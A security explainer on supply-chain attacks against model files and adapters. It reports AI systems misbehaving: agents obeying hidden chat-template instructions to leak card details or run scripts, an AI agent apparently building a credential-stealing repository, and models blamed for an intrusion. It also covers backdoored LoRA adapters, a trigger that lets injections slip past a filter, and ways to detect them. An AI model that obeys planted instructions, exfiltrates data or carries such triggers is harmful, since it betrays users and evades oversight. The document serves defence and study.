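| A request for part of a tensor could go beyond its shape | Low | The reader checks requests against the shape |
| JSON parsers treat repeated keys differently | Low | The developers improved the documentation |
| Most Python dependencies had no minimum version | Low | The developers specified versions |
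| The reader accepted empty tensors | Informational | The developers reversed a fix, because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors |
| Saving a file could crash on faulty JSON | Informational | The developers removed the unchecked step |
| The reader did not look for infinite or not-a-number values | Informational | The developers documented this |
| The conversion tool loaded pickles without restrictions | Undetermined | The tool shows a warning and asks for confirmation |

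Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, all except the one about empty tensors. But the responses to the findings on repeated keys, invalid numbers and the conversion tool only improved the documentation or added a warning, so the library's users still have to deal with these three problems themselves.

The audit is good evidence that the design is sound, but it covered one version of one library and took two person-weeks. EleutherAI, which commissioned it with Hugging Face and Stability AI, acknowledged that nobody can prove there are no flaws. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended eventually replacing the JSON header with a binary one that developers could specify completely. Safetensors still uses JSON, so readers with different JSON parsers can interpret the same header differently.

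### Polyglot files

The missing check on trailing data made it easy to create polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats. Some formats, including ZIP and PDF, allow unrelated data before their own contents. An attacker could therefore append a ZIP archive to a safetensors file, and both safetensors and ZIP readers would accept the result. Keras models are ZIP archives, so the same file could contain a harmless safetensors model and a backdoored Keras model. A scanner might examine only the safetensors model while another program loaded the Keras model.

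Dahlgren and colleagues made safetensors polyglots with four formats. Their audit report is also a polyglot, a PDF that readers can unzip to get the four examples.

Safetensors now requires tensors to cover the whole data area, which leaves no room for an appended archive. According to Hugging Face's specification, this rule is meant to prevent polyglot files. A similar check on GGUF files might have exposed the Windows program that Düzgün found stored after the weights.

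The rule does not prevent every polyglot. Many formats begin with a signature, and an attacker can choose a header length whose bytes match one. A low cap on the header length makes this harder. With a cap of one megabyte, the last five of the file's first eight bytes must be zero, which rules out many signatures. The attacker could also store another file's contents as a tensor, which the rule allows because those bytes fill a legitimate range. It therefore remains safest to let only a safetensors reader open the file.

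### When two readers disagree

Two programs can also interpret the same file differently when both treat it as safetensors. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues call such disagreements parser differentials. They consider these and insufficient checking to be two common patterns behind input-handling bugs.

If a header repeats a JSON key, for example by describing the tensor `a` twice, a parser might use the first description, use the last, or reject the file. Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last, while Dahlgren and colleagues found a popular Go parser that keeps the first. A scanner could therefore approve one set of tensors and the model software could then load another.

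The current specification forbids repeated keys but warns that "not all parsers may respect this", and Hugging Face's own reader may not. Version 0.7.0 collects the tensor descriptions in a hash map, which holds one value per key. According to docs.rs' *MapFirstKeyWins*, the underlying Rust library keeps the last value by default when it fills such a map. This suggests that a repeated tensor name would pass as long as the surviving descriptions met the other rules, although Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that the reader's JSON library rejects duplicates. To enforce the specification, a service should test for this with a harmless file and add its own check if necessary. In Python, the `object_pairs_hook` option of the built-in JSON parser lets a program see every key, including repeats.

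Parsing the file only once, as in the safetensors-only policy, also prevents these disagreements. If later programs need a file, the service can write a new one from the checked tensors and discard the original header. The new file has no repeated keys, unusual JSON or unexpected metadata that a later reader could interpret differently. Its digest will usually differ from the upload's, so the service needs to record both digests.

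### Limits for adapters

A correctly formatted file can still be useless or harmful as an adapter. A service knows which base model an adapter is for, so it can apply much tighter limits than a general-purpose weight reader.

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tensor names | Exactly one A and one B for each matrix that the configuration selects, and nothing else |
| Shapes | B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where d and k come from the base model |
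| Rank | The same r in A, B and the configuration, between 1 and a fixed maximum |
| Total memory | A cap on the size of all tensors after conversion to the number type the model uses |
| Values | No infinite or not-a-number values, before or after conversion |

The table describes an ordinary LoRA. Some valid adapters contain other tensors or use different ranks for different layers, and a service that supports them needs separate rules for each kind. It should not ignore tensor names it does not recognise, because an unknown name may mean the adapter was made for another base model, which is a common mistake on public hubs.

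Capping the rank limits both memory and computation. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank r stores 8,192 × r numbers. At rank 2,048, the adapter is as large as the full matrix, so a higher rank would save no space. The median rank in Kliukovkin's census was 16, so a service could set a maximum of 128 or 256 and still accept most adapters.

The service needs a cap on memory as well as file size. Safetensors supports numbers as small as four bits, and a program that converts them to 32 bits needs eight times as much memory as the file. Merging needs even more memory, because the product BA is as large as the base model's matrix. The service should also cap the number of tensors, because even empty tensors take time and memory to process. In an ordinary LoRA, the shape check already rejects empty tensors.

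A NaN ("not a number") is a result with no numerical meaning, such as zero divided by zero. Any ordinary calculation with a NaN gives another NaN. A single NaN in row i of B therefore turns all of row i in BA into NaNs, and merging the adapter spreads them to the same row of the base model's matrix. Later layers mix that row's output with the rest, so one NaN can ruin the model's entire answer. If a hosted service merged such an adapter into a shared copy of the base model, it would affect every customer using that copy.

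Checking for these values requires reading all the weights, which is quick for a 160 MiB file. The service should repeat the check after conversion, because a value of 100,000 is valid as a 32-bit number but too large for the common 16-bit type F16, whose maximum is 65,504. Such values are not always malicious. They also occur in broken adapters, like those that Liu, Je and colleagues discarded.

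The loader should parse the configuration file as strictly as the header and reject any value outside the expected range. A rank of zero, for example, would make the program divide by zero when it calculates α/r, and an enormous alpha could produce infinite values from ordinary weights.

### Flaws in GGUF readers

Missing checks have caused serious flaws in programs that read GGUF, another format that contains data and no pickle. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in llama.cpp, a program that runs language models. The overflow occurs in the function that opens a GGUF file and could make the program read or write outside the memory it had reserved. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10.

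The llama.cpp developers fixed it in July 2025, but their fix missed some calculations in the same source file. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) explains how an attacker could exploit them. An overflow produced a size that was too small, so the program reserved too little memory and then copied at least 528 bytes of attacker-chosen data from the file past the end of it. The developers fixed this in build b8146. A weight reader should therefore use checked arithmetic for every value that comes from a file, because correcting only the calculation in a bug report may leave the same mistake nearby.

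Another llama.cpp flaw closely resembles the 2^32 by 2^32 example. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) reports that certain tensor dimensions made the program calculate a size of about 4 megabytes for a tensor that needed exabytes. The tensor passed the memory checks, and later processing could write past the reserved memory. An attacker might have been able to use this to run code, even though the file contained no instructions.

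Missing checks can also expose private data. Ollama, a program for running language models locally or on a server, accepted GGUF files in which a tensor's stated position and size extended past the end of the file. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) reports that a remote attacker could use this to read the server's memory without logging in. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, whose researchers discovered the flaw, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. Checking each tensor's byte range against the file's size would have prevented it.

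A project can also apply a limit in one reader and omit it in another. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to a mailing list in May, reports that llama.cpp's C++ reader rejects tensors with more than four dimensions but its Python reader does not. A malicious file could make the Python reader, which is used in tools for inspecting and converting files, try to read about 32 gigabytes. The person who posted the advisory did so on the day of the discovery and assigned the severity ratings, so the ratings are less reliable than the comparison of the two readers.

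The same advisory criticises the C++ reader for setting its limits far too high, allowing text strings of up to a gigabyte and lists of up to about a billion items. Each limit might seem reasonable alone, but together they permit a list of strings that would take an exabyte of memory. A reader therefore needs to limit total memory as well as the size of each string and list.

### Memory-safe languages, fuzzing and sandboxes

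Developers will sometimes forget a check, so a service should also limit the damage from mistakes, for example by using a memory-safe language such as Rust. Dahlgren and colleagues rated the safetensors library's arithmetic and data handling "weak" in 2023 but its memory safety "strong". Because the library is written in Rust, the overflow they found could crash a program but was unlikely to let an attacker take control of it. The checks are still necessary because a crash can interrupt a shared service.

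Memory-safe languages also let programmers turn off some of their protection. Ollama is written mainly in Go, which normally prevents programs from reading beyond the end of an array. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, describes a separate Ollama vulnerability, CVE-2026-5757, in the code that compresses a model's weights. The code used the file's element count without checking it, and called Go's `unsafe.Slice` function, which does not check that the memory is really there. Reviewers should look especially closely at code that bypasses these protections when its inputs come from a file.

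Fuzzing can find missing checks before an attacker does. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on altered or randomly generated files and records crashes and excessive memory use. For safetensors, it helps to start from valid files and change one part at a time, because most random files fail at the header length and never reach the later checks. The library already had fuzzers in 2023, and its tests ran over 87% of its lines, but few of those tests covered invalid files. The current tests include files with an oversized header, overlapping ranges, overflowing shapes, missing bytes and extra data at the end. Anyone who writes another reader can check that it rejects the same files. Running two readers on the same altered files also reveals differences in what they accept, such as the overflowing shape that only safetensors-cpp accepted.

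A sandbox limits the damage from flaws that testing misses. A hosted service can parse uploads in the same kind of isolation it would use to convert pickles, so that other customers' jobs continue if a file crashes or takes over the parser. The service should first copy the upload to where the customer cannot change it, so that it loads the same file it checked. It should also do a simple check of the sizes of tensors that come out of the sandbox, since an attacker who controls the parser could send anything.

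## Code that arrives beside the weights

A strict safetensors reader examines only the weight file, but a repository on a model hub usually holds several others. Some specify which classes the loading library should use, some contain Python code, and some are templates for building the model's input. The library acts on these files when it loads or runs the model, so they can let an attacker run code even if all the weights are in safetensors.

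### Why some models need their own code

Libraries such as Transformers include code for the common architectures, so most models need only a configuration file that names one of them. If a new architecture has parts the library lacks, such as an unusual way of encoding word order, its developers publish Python files with the weights. Without these files, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand.

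In Transformers, an entry called `auto_map` in the model's `config.json` gives the Python file that defines each custom class. Diffusers has a similar arrangement for pipelines, the objects that coordinate the parts of an image generator. Both libraries import the file, and its code runs with all the permissions of the user's program.

Few models need custom code, and an ordinary LoRA needs none. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope. But some well-known models, such as the language model DeepSeek-R1, do need it, so even careful users get into the habit of allowing it.

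### The `trust_remote_code` setting

Transformers and Diffusers are supposed to run a repository's Python files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Without that setting, loading a model that needs custom code stops with an error. The setting does not inspect the code or limit what the code can do once it runs.

Many developers misunderstand what the setting allows. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions of it and its PyTorch equivalent, and found that some people thought it only let the library read metadata. Others confused it with choosing a revision, a particular saved version of a repository. The example code on Hugging Face's model pages often includes the setting without a warning.

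The hubs offer little protection against this code. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms in the study ran custom code in a full sandbox, and only Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, including ClamAV and PickleScan, on the repositories they collected. The scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs during loading, but this is weak evidence of safety because they mainly examine weight files. A separate search for known malware patterns mostly matched harmless file-format markers. The study therefore found a large amount of unexamined code but no evidence of widespread attacks.

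### Configuration that overrode the user's refusal

Refusing permission helps only if the library enforces the refusal, and in 2026 researchers reported several cases in which it did not. Two of them began with a configuration file. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that such files could trigger unauthorised code and had been largely ignored by researchers. The paper's detection tool, which uses a language model to read each configuration together with the code that processes it, flagged thousands of repositories and files on Hugging Face as suspicious, which does not mean that anyone confirmed an attack.

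OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers read `config.json`. The library copied every field from the file into its own settings, including one meant only for internal use. That field could name another repository on the hub, and Transformers would download and run code from there without checking `trust_remote_code`. The repository the victim chose did not have to contain any Python, so someone searching its files for code would have found none.

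The other flaw concerned LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. Loading it also loads the configuration of a second model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers took the value of `trust_remote_code` for this second load from the downloaded `config.json`. An attacker could therefore set it to `True` in that file, even if the user had explicitly set it to `False`.

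In both cases the library let an untrusted file set a value that only the user or the library's own code should control. Similarly, the Keras and Skops flaws let text in a file invoke code the developers had not meant to allow. A safer loader copies only expected fields from a configuration file and takes every security setting from the program that called it.

### Checking one thing and loading another

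A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is an interval between a program's check of something and its use of it. If the thing changes in that interval, the program uses something it never checked. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced three flaws in Diffusers to a gap of this kind. Before version 0.38.0, the library loaded a pipeline from the hub in three steps:

1. It downloaded the configuration file and checked whether the repository asked for custom code. If so, and the user had not given permission, it stopped.
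2. It downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request.
3. It read the configuration again from the downloaded copy and imported any custom code it found.

Step 3 had no check of its own, so any trick that made custom code visible there but not in step 1 bypassed the user's refusal.

CVE-2026-45804 arose because each request fetched the newest version of the repository by default, so an attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could run code that the check had not seen. Zaban and Shani measured the interval at about 0.3 seconds. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a repository for the first time, spread evenly over the day, an average of 0.035 of them would be in that interval when the attacker made the change, so the attacker would need about 29 attempts to reach one person. People who started their download just after the change would get the usual error,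 which might expose the attack. The flaw is therefore a danger mainly in very popular repositories.

CVE-2026-44827 was much easier to exploit because nothing had to change during the download. If the user did not name a custom pipeline, the check treated the model as having no custom code. But the loader converted the missing value to text and looked for a Python file with that text as its name, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-44827*. An attacker could supply such a file while keeping the configuration normal in appearance and the model working.

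CVE-2026-44513 covers three more variants. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and pipeline code from another, and Diffusers looked for custom code only in the first. In the other two, the model was already in a local folder. Diffusers ran the check only in its download function, which it did not call for local files, so it imported the code unchecked.

Zaban and Shani classify all of these as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, although only the first depends on time. The rest are closer to the disagreements between two safetensors readers, since one part of the library interpreted the same input differently from another or never checked it. Version 0.38.0 fixes all of them by performing the check where the library loads the code, because every route passes through that point.

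Zaban and Shani also reported a problem in Transformers that affects users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. Some loading functions read the configuration from one revision but fetch the code from the newest one. If the owner of a respected repository, or someone who has taken over the account, briefly adds malicious code, some users will run it. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file, but runs the file anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

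The gap between checking the code and running it is much longer when people do the checking themselves. The Diffusers error message links to the newest version of the custom code so that users can inspect it. Someone who reads and approves the file today but loads the model tomorrow may run a version they have never seen.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that converts a conversation into the one continuous sequence of text a language model reads, and marks who wrote each message. Most templates are written in Jinja, a language with conditions and loops, and software runs the template before every reply. GGUF files include the template in their metadata. Safetensors models come with templates too, as Düzgün notes, but outside the weight file, for example in `chat_template.jinja`.

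A malicious template can attack the computer directly if the software runs Jinja without restrictions, as the library llama-cpp-python did until its developers fixed CVE-2024-34359. Running templates in a sandbox prevents this, but a template can still add instructions to the model's input, because templates are designed to add text. The user never sees the added text in the chat window.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such instructions work in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They altered the templates of 18 models so that a certain phrase in the user's message added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. This acts like a backdoor but leaves the weights unchanged. When the phrase was used with the altered template, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. With only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy changed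 by about two percentage points. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a medical doctor" instead of a priest.

The attack worked in all four programs used to run the models, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports a similar attack, also without retraining, on six open and three closed models.

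Agents make the problem worse. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent an altered template that took effect when a payment form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. Four trials are very few, but the method also worked in larger tests, though less reliably. On the AgentDojo benchmark, two models followed the hidden instruction in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third did so in 19%.

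Defences designed to stop malicious instructions in web pages and emails did little, because the template places its text among the system instructions, which models are trained to obey. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

### What an adapter alone can trigger

None of the five numbered flaws in Transformers and Diffusers affects someone who loads only a LoRA's weight file and adapter configuration into a base model they already have. Each requires loading a whole model or pipeline, or code from a second repository.

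| Flaw | What the victim has to load | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | A model whose `config.json` the attacker wrote | Transformers before 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | A LightGlue model whose `config.json` the attacker wrote | Transformers 5.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | A pipeline repository with an extra Python file | Diffusers before 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | A pipeline repository that changes during its first download | Diffusers before 0.38.0 |
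| CVE-2026-44513 | A local pipeline that includes custom code, or pipeline code that the user requests from the attacker's repository | Diffusers before 0.38.0 |

An adapter's configuration usually names a base model, and some loading functions, including a few in PEFT, fetch that model automatically. An attacker could name their own repository there, and a vulnerable library would then load everything in it. Home users are more exposed to this than hosted services, which normally run adapters on their own base models.

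Chat templates are a more direct danger. An adapter repository can include tokenizer files, which prepare text for the model, and these may include a chat template. If the user's software loads these files from the adapter's repository instead of the base model's, the adapter's author decides what text the model receives.

### The GGUF campaign

The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face used altered chat templates in real attacks. They came from two accounts.

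The first account, Mir2k, published two models advertised as free of the usual content restrictions. After its last tensor, each file contained a trojan, a malicious program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The account uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November 2026 with normal templates. On 26 November it replaced the templates with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a certain command. If the user ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

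The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam pictures, and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that loading the model did not start the trojan. People who downloaded the files before 26 November have the trojan on their disks but not the template that would lead them to run it.

The second account, timdedid, targeted agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the account's three models were identical and had 482 downloads. Whenever the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is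 unknown.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day, Cornelißen found a copy of one of the models on Ollama's site, with 173 downloads and the same digest as the malicious file. Removing a repository does not remove the copies other people have made.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This is a minimum, because the scan looked only for particular signs in templates and after the weights, and would have missed other methods. Safetensors would have kept the trojan out of the space after the last tensor, but it would not have prevented the attack on agents, which needed only a template.

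### The AI agent that stole its own passwords

JFrog's report on the other campaign, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, appeared on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's summary describes an account that published what looked like a retrained Llama model. The files were designed to steal credentials, and the repository had three ways to run its code:

- The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`.
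- Two pickle files contained the same code, for anyone who loaded them without restrictions.
- The chat template tried to break out of Jinja and run commands.

The code collected passwords and access keys from the running program's settings, along with any key for Kubernetes, a system that manages large groups of servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine that had uploaded it. The stolen data included an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From this, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on the model GPT-5.4, had built and tested the repository. The person directing the agent has not been identified.

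The agent then published nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would respond. Five hours after releasing the first model, the account released another that had no weights. This was the model for which Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for the storage folders and databases of what appears to be a specific model-hosting platform, so the attacker may have had a target in mind.

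Existing protections would have blocked each attack route in the first repository. PyTorch 2.6 and later won't load the pickles by default, Transformers runs templates in a sandbox, and the Python files need the user's permission to run. But a user needed all three protections, because an attack could succeed if any one was missing.

### Does the weight format still matter?

A safetensors repository can still run code through its configuration, its Python files and perhaps its template, which limits the benefit of switching away from pickle. For someone who loads strangers' complete repositories with `trust_remote_code` turned on, the format of the weights makes almost no difference. The Transformers and Diffusers flaws also worked regardless of the weights' format.

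Despite this objection, the format of the weights matters because users need the weights but can do without most of the other files in a repository. They can refuse the Python files, write their own configuration and take the template from the original developer. These precautions don't help if the weights are a pickle, because loading them can itself run code. If the weights are in safetensors, users can discard everything else and keep a file that cannot run code unless the software reading it has a bug. They still need the other defences, but several of those achieve little without safetensors.

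The remaining routes are also easier to close. Calling functions is part of how pickle works, whereas the five numbered flaws were mistakes that developers could correct without breaking other people's models. Most users lose little by refusing custom code, since fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories include any. Kellas and colleagues found pickles in about 45% of the popular repositories they counted. The two figures cover different sets of repositories, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much.

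### Defences for a repository

The quickest improvement is to update to Transformers 5.3.0 or later and Diffusers 0.38.0 or later. Updates fix only known flaws, but the measures below would have limited the damage from these flaws even before they were discovered.

**Fetching only named files**, such as a LoRA's weight file and configuration, keeps out Python files as well as pickles, so the library cannot import Python code from the downloaded folder. For a whole image pipeline, the same rule would have kept out the extra file that CVE-2026-44827 required. It would not have stopped CVE-2026-4372, because in that case Transformers itself fetched the code from another repository.

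A hosted service can keep its own local, reviewed configuration, along with a tokenizer and chat template, for each base model it supports. It then needs only a few values from an adapter's configuration, such as the rank, alpha and the layers to change. It should use the base model's name only to choose from its own list, never as an address to download from. Reviewing the configuration matters more than storing it locally, since two of the Diffusers variants affected files that were already local.

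People who run GGUF models can replace the template in the file with one they have checked, and ThreatRoundup recommends using the `--chat-template-file` option to do so. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, so a hub or a company could also compare each one with the original developer's version and examine those that differ.

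**Pinning the revision** means requesting a specific version of a repository by its commit hash, a long identifier that always refers to the same contents. The program then gets the version the user reviewed, even if the owner has since changed the repository. A branch name such as `main` doesn't guarantee this, because it always points to the newest version. Pinning would have closed the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers and protected users who reviewed a Mir2k model on 25 November from the new template on the 26th.

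They would still have had the trojan, because pinning preserves whatever was in the reviewed version. A pin also covers only one repository, so if the configuration refers to a second one, the program has to pin that separately or refuse to use it.

A service can download files in one process and load them in another that has no access to the network or to secrets. This would have stopped attacks using CVE-2026-4372, because Transformers could not have fetched the attacker's code. Hugging Face's libraries have an offline mode, but malicious code can ignore that setting, so the operating system or container should block the connection.

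Allowing connections only to trusted sites is not enough. In JFrog's case, the stolen data went to Hugging Face, which many companies' systems must reach to download models. For machines that need that access, ThreatRoundup suggests blocking uploads at the proxy, the server that relays their traffic.

The loading process should also have only the passwords and access keys it needs. Zaban and Shani describe a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face in which a malicious dataset ran code on one machine, and the intruder then collected credentials there and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards. Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends "unglamorous" defences such as controlling outgoing traffic and managing credentials carefully (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs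 in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

If a model needs custom code to run, the user can read the Python files at a pinned revision, copy them into their own project and load them from there, still inside a sandbox. If nobody on the team can judge the code, choosing a model that the library already supports is safer.

These measures protect the loading step, but an altered template takes effect later, by changing the model's answers. Home users should run a command that a model prints only if they understand it, and should not give a local agent shell access on the computer where they keep their accounts.

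## Harmful behaviour in well-formed adapter weights

An adapter's weights can make a model give answers chosen by an attacker even if the repository contains no code and no altered template. In a backdoored adapter, this behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a topic. Users do not know the trigger and may type it by accident. Safetensors and strict parsing do not prevent this attack.

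### Why file checks do not find a backdoor

A backdoored adapter can pass every check that a strict safetensors reader makes, as well as the tighter limits for adapters, because its file needs nothing unusual. Its A and B matrices can have the same names and shapes as those of a harmless adapter and differ only in their values. The harm comes from the combined effect of millions of these values with the model's own weights and the user's input, so no single value is malicious on its own.

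Adapter weights are "executable" in the sense that they determine what the model does, and a parser cannot determine what the model ought to do. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gives the example of a coding model that starts sending its web requests to a different address. This is an attack if the supplier added it secretly, but correct behaviour if the customer asked for it because they are moving to a new domain.

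### How reliably backdoors work

In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a method they call MasqLoRA to make backdoored adapters for two popular image models, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL 1.0. With an adapter loaded, the models generated cars for the prompt "a photo of a car", but for "a photo of a cool car" they generated a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the version of the adapter. The researchers generated 5,000 images per version with each prompt and classified them with another AI model. The backdoor worked 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

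They compared these adapters with two controls. An ordinary car adapter never produced the attacker's subject, and an adapter trained in the standard way on the same poisoned pictures produced it only about 5% of the time. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the backdoored adapters' normal pictures matched their prompts slightly less well than the ordinary adapter's, scoring 31.4 against 32.4 on a common measure, a difference few users would notice.

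Backdoors in adapters for artistic styles were less reliable. Adding "high-quality" to the prompt produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images in 75% to 88% of cases, depending on the style and the kind of image. But many people habitually add such words to their prompts, so this trigger could affect far more users than "cool car".

*LoRATK* (Liu and colleagues) tests whether an attacker can train one backdoor for language models and merge it into many adapters made by other people. The hidden behaviours were answering harmful requests, giving hostile replies and refusing ordinary requests. The table shows results for the paper's recommended method, as percentages averaged over several kinds of adapter.

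| Base model and task | Original adapter's score | Score with the backdoor added | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense reasoning | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6 |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense reasoning | 86.2 | 85.7 | 72.6 |
| Mistral 7B, medical questions | 60.0 | 57.5 | 99.4 |
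| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.3 | 26.3 | 99.4 |

The results for the two models are not directly comparable, because any one of several triggers worked on Llama, whereas Mistral needed several together. On both models, the adapters lost little ability in reasoning and medicine but eight to ten points in programming. Someone with the original adapter could notice that loss, but a user who compared the adapter only with the base model might still be pleased with it, since Llama alone scored just 70.4 on commonsense reasoning.

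An attacker can also copy a popular adapter and republish it with a backdoor. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, a paper for the security conference NDSS, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that the attacker does not need the original training data. They tested six public adapters and measured how often the hidden behaviour appeared with and without the trigger.

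| What the adapter does | Success with the trigger | Hidden behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether text is safe | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| Chats | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Masks personal information | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Answers medical questions | 67.1% | 33.8% |
| Writes Russian satirical news | 94.0% | 13.8% |
| Turns questions into database queries | 94.5% | 25.8% |

On the first four adapters, the method produced 50% to 70% fewer false triggers than earlier attacks. Even so, two of the adapters showed the hidden behaviour on about a third of the test inputs that had no trigger, which could reveal the backdoor. None of the adapters' scores on their advertised tasks fell by more than 1.5 points out of 100, and some improved, so a user who runs only the usual benchmark would conclude that the adapter is fine.

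### What sets a backdoor off

Phrases other than the one an attacker trains with can often trigger a backdoor too. Lelle studied adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B that sort prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unwanted instructions into a model's input. The backdoor made the adapter label an injection as harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, so anyone who knew the phrase could get past the filter.

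With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the attack succeeded on all 60 injections in the test set. Accuracy on unaltered prompts was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poison.

Lelle then tried 42 phrases on adapters with different amounts of poison. In the most heavily poisoned adapter, references to other RFC documents worked as triggers 96% of the time, compared with 17% for references with the same structure to other organisations' standards and 3% for random phrases. The adapter had apparently learned to react to the word "RFC" rather than to technical references in general. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation (a token is a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit).

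The learned trigger also depended on the base model. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same training phrase produced a backdoor that reacted to the much more common word "per". A longer trigger made of ordinary English words worked only when the wording stayed close to the original. Testing one example of a class of triggers therefore doesn't cover the whole class.

Larger models were easier to attack. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 31% of the time on the 1.5B model and 96% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

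### A 35 MB adapter trained in six minutes

In *LoRA backdoor threat* (September 2026), the software company Red Hat reproduced an attack that the security group originsec had demonstrated. The target was an assistant for drug researchers that was built on the small language model Qwen 2.5 0.5B and could send email. Whenever a prompt contained confidential drug data, the adapter made the model email the data to an outside address and then answer as usual. Researchers would therefore trigger the attack during their normal work.

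The adapter was a 35 MB safetensors file, and training it took about six minutes on one RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. That time excludes designing the attack and preparing the examples, but an attacker can create a backdoor once and merge it into many adapters, as in *LoRATK*.

Red Hat tried four prompts, and the base model leaked nothing. With the adapter, the model leaked data on both prompts involving confidential information and behaved correctly on the other two, a request to email a colleague and a question about public information. The email tool only wrote to a local file, and all the data were invented. The test shows that the attack is possible, but four prompts are too few to show how often it would succeed.

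A rule that let the assistant email only the company's own addresses would have blocked the leak, whatever the weights contained.

Red Hat also warns about a vLLM setting that lets clients load adapters into a running server. The setting is off by default and, according to a comment in vLLM's source code, is meant only for local development. If an operator turns it on in production without restricting access, anyone who can reach the server can change how the model behaves. Red Hat recommends loading approved adapters at start-up instead, which doesn't require the products it sells, unlike most of its other advice.

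### Testing behaviour or examining weights

A defender can look for a backdoor by running the adapter on test inputs or by calculating statistics from its weights. The second method is quicker and doesn't require guessing the trigger, but when developed on one base model it has worked poorly on others.

Lelle tried both on 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters for the 1.5B model. The behavioural test added each of 21 phrases to the start of known injections and counted how many the adapter labelled harmless. An adapter looked suspicious if one phrase worked much better than the rest, or if the average was high. The test caught all 30 backdoored adapters as long as the phrases included a reference to an RFC, even if the exact trigger was missing. Without any such reference, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic.

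The weight test measured how much the size of the adapter's changes varied across the model's matrices. It took less than a second and also separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. Lelle reports its performance as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 1.00 on the 1.5B model to 0.65 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B. The threshold for rank 16 also failed when the rank changed, flagging every clean adapter at rank 32 and missing every backdoored one at rank 8.

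The behavioural test's threshold worked on the other two models without adjustment, although Lelle checked only seven adapters on one and four on the other. Neither test flagged any of the four clean adapters for the 1.5B model, but four are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still clear all four about 6% of the time.

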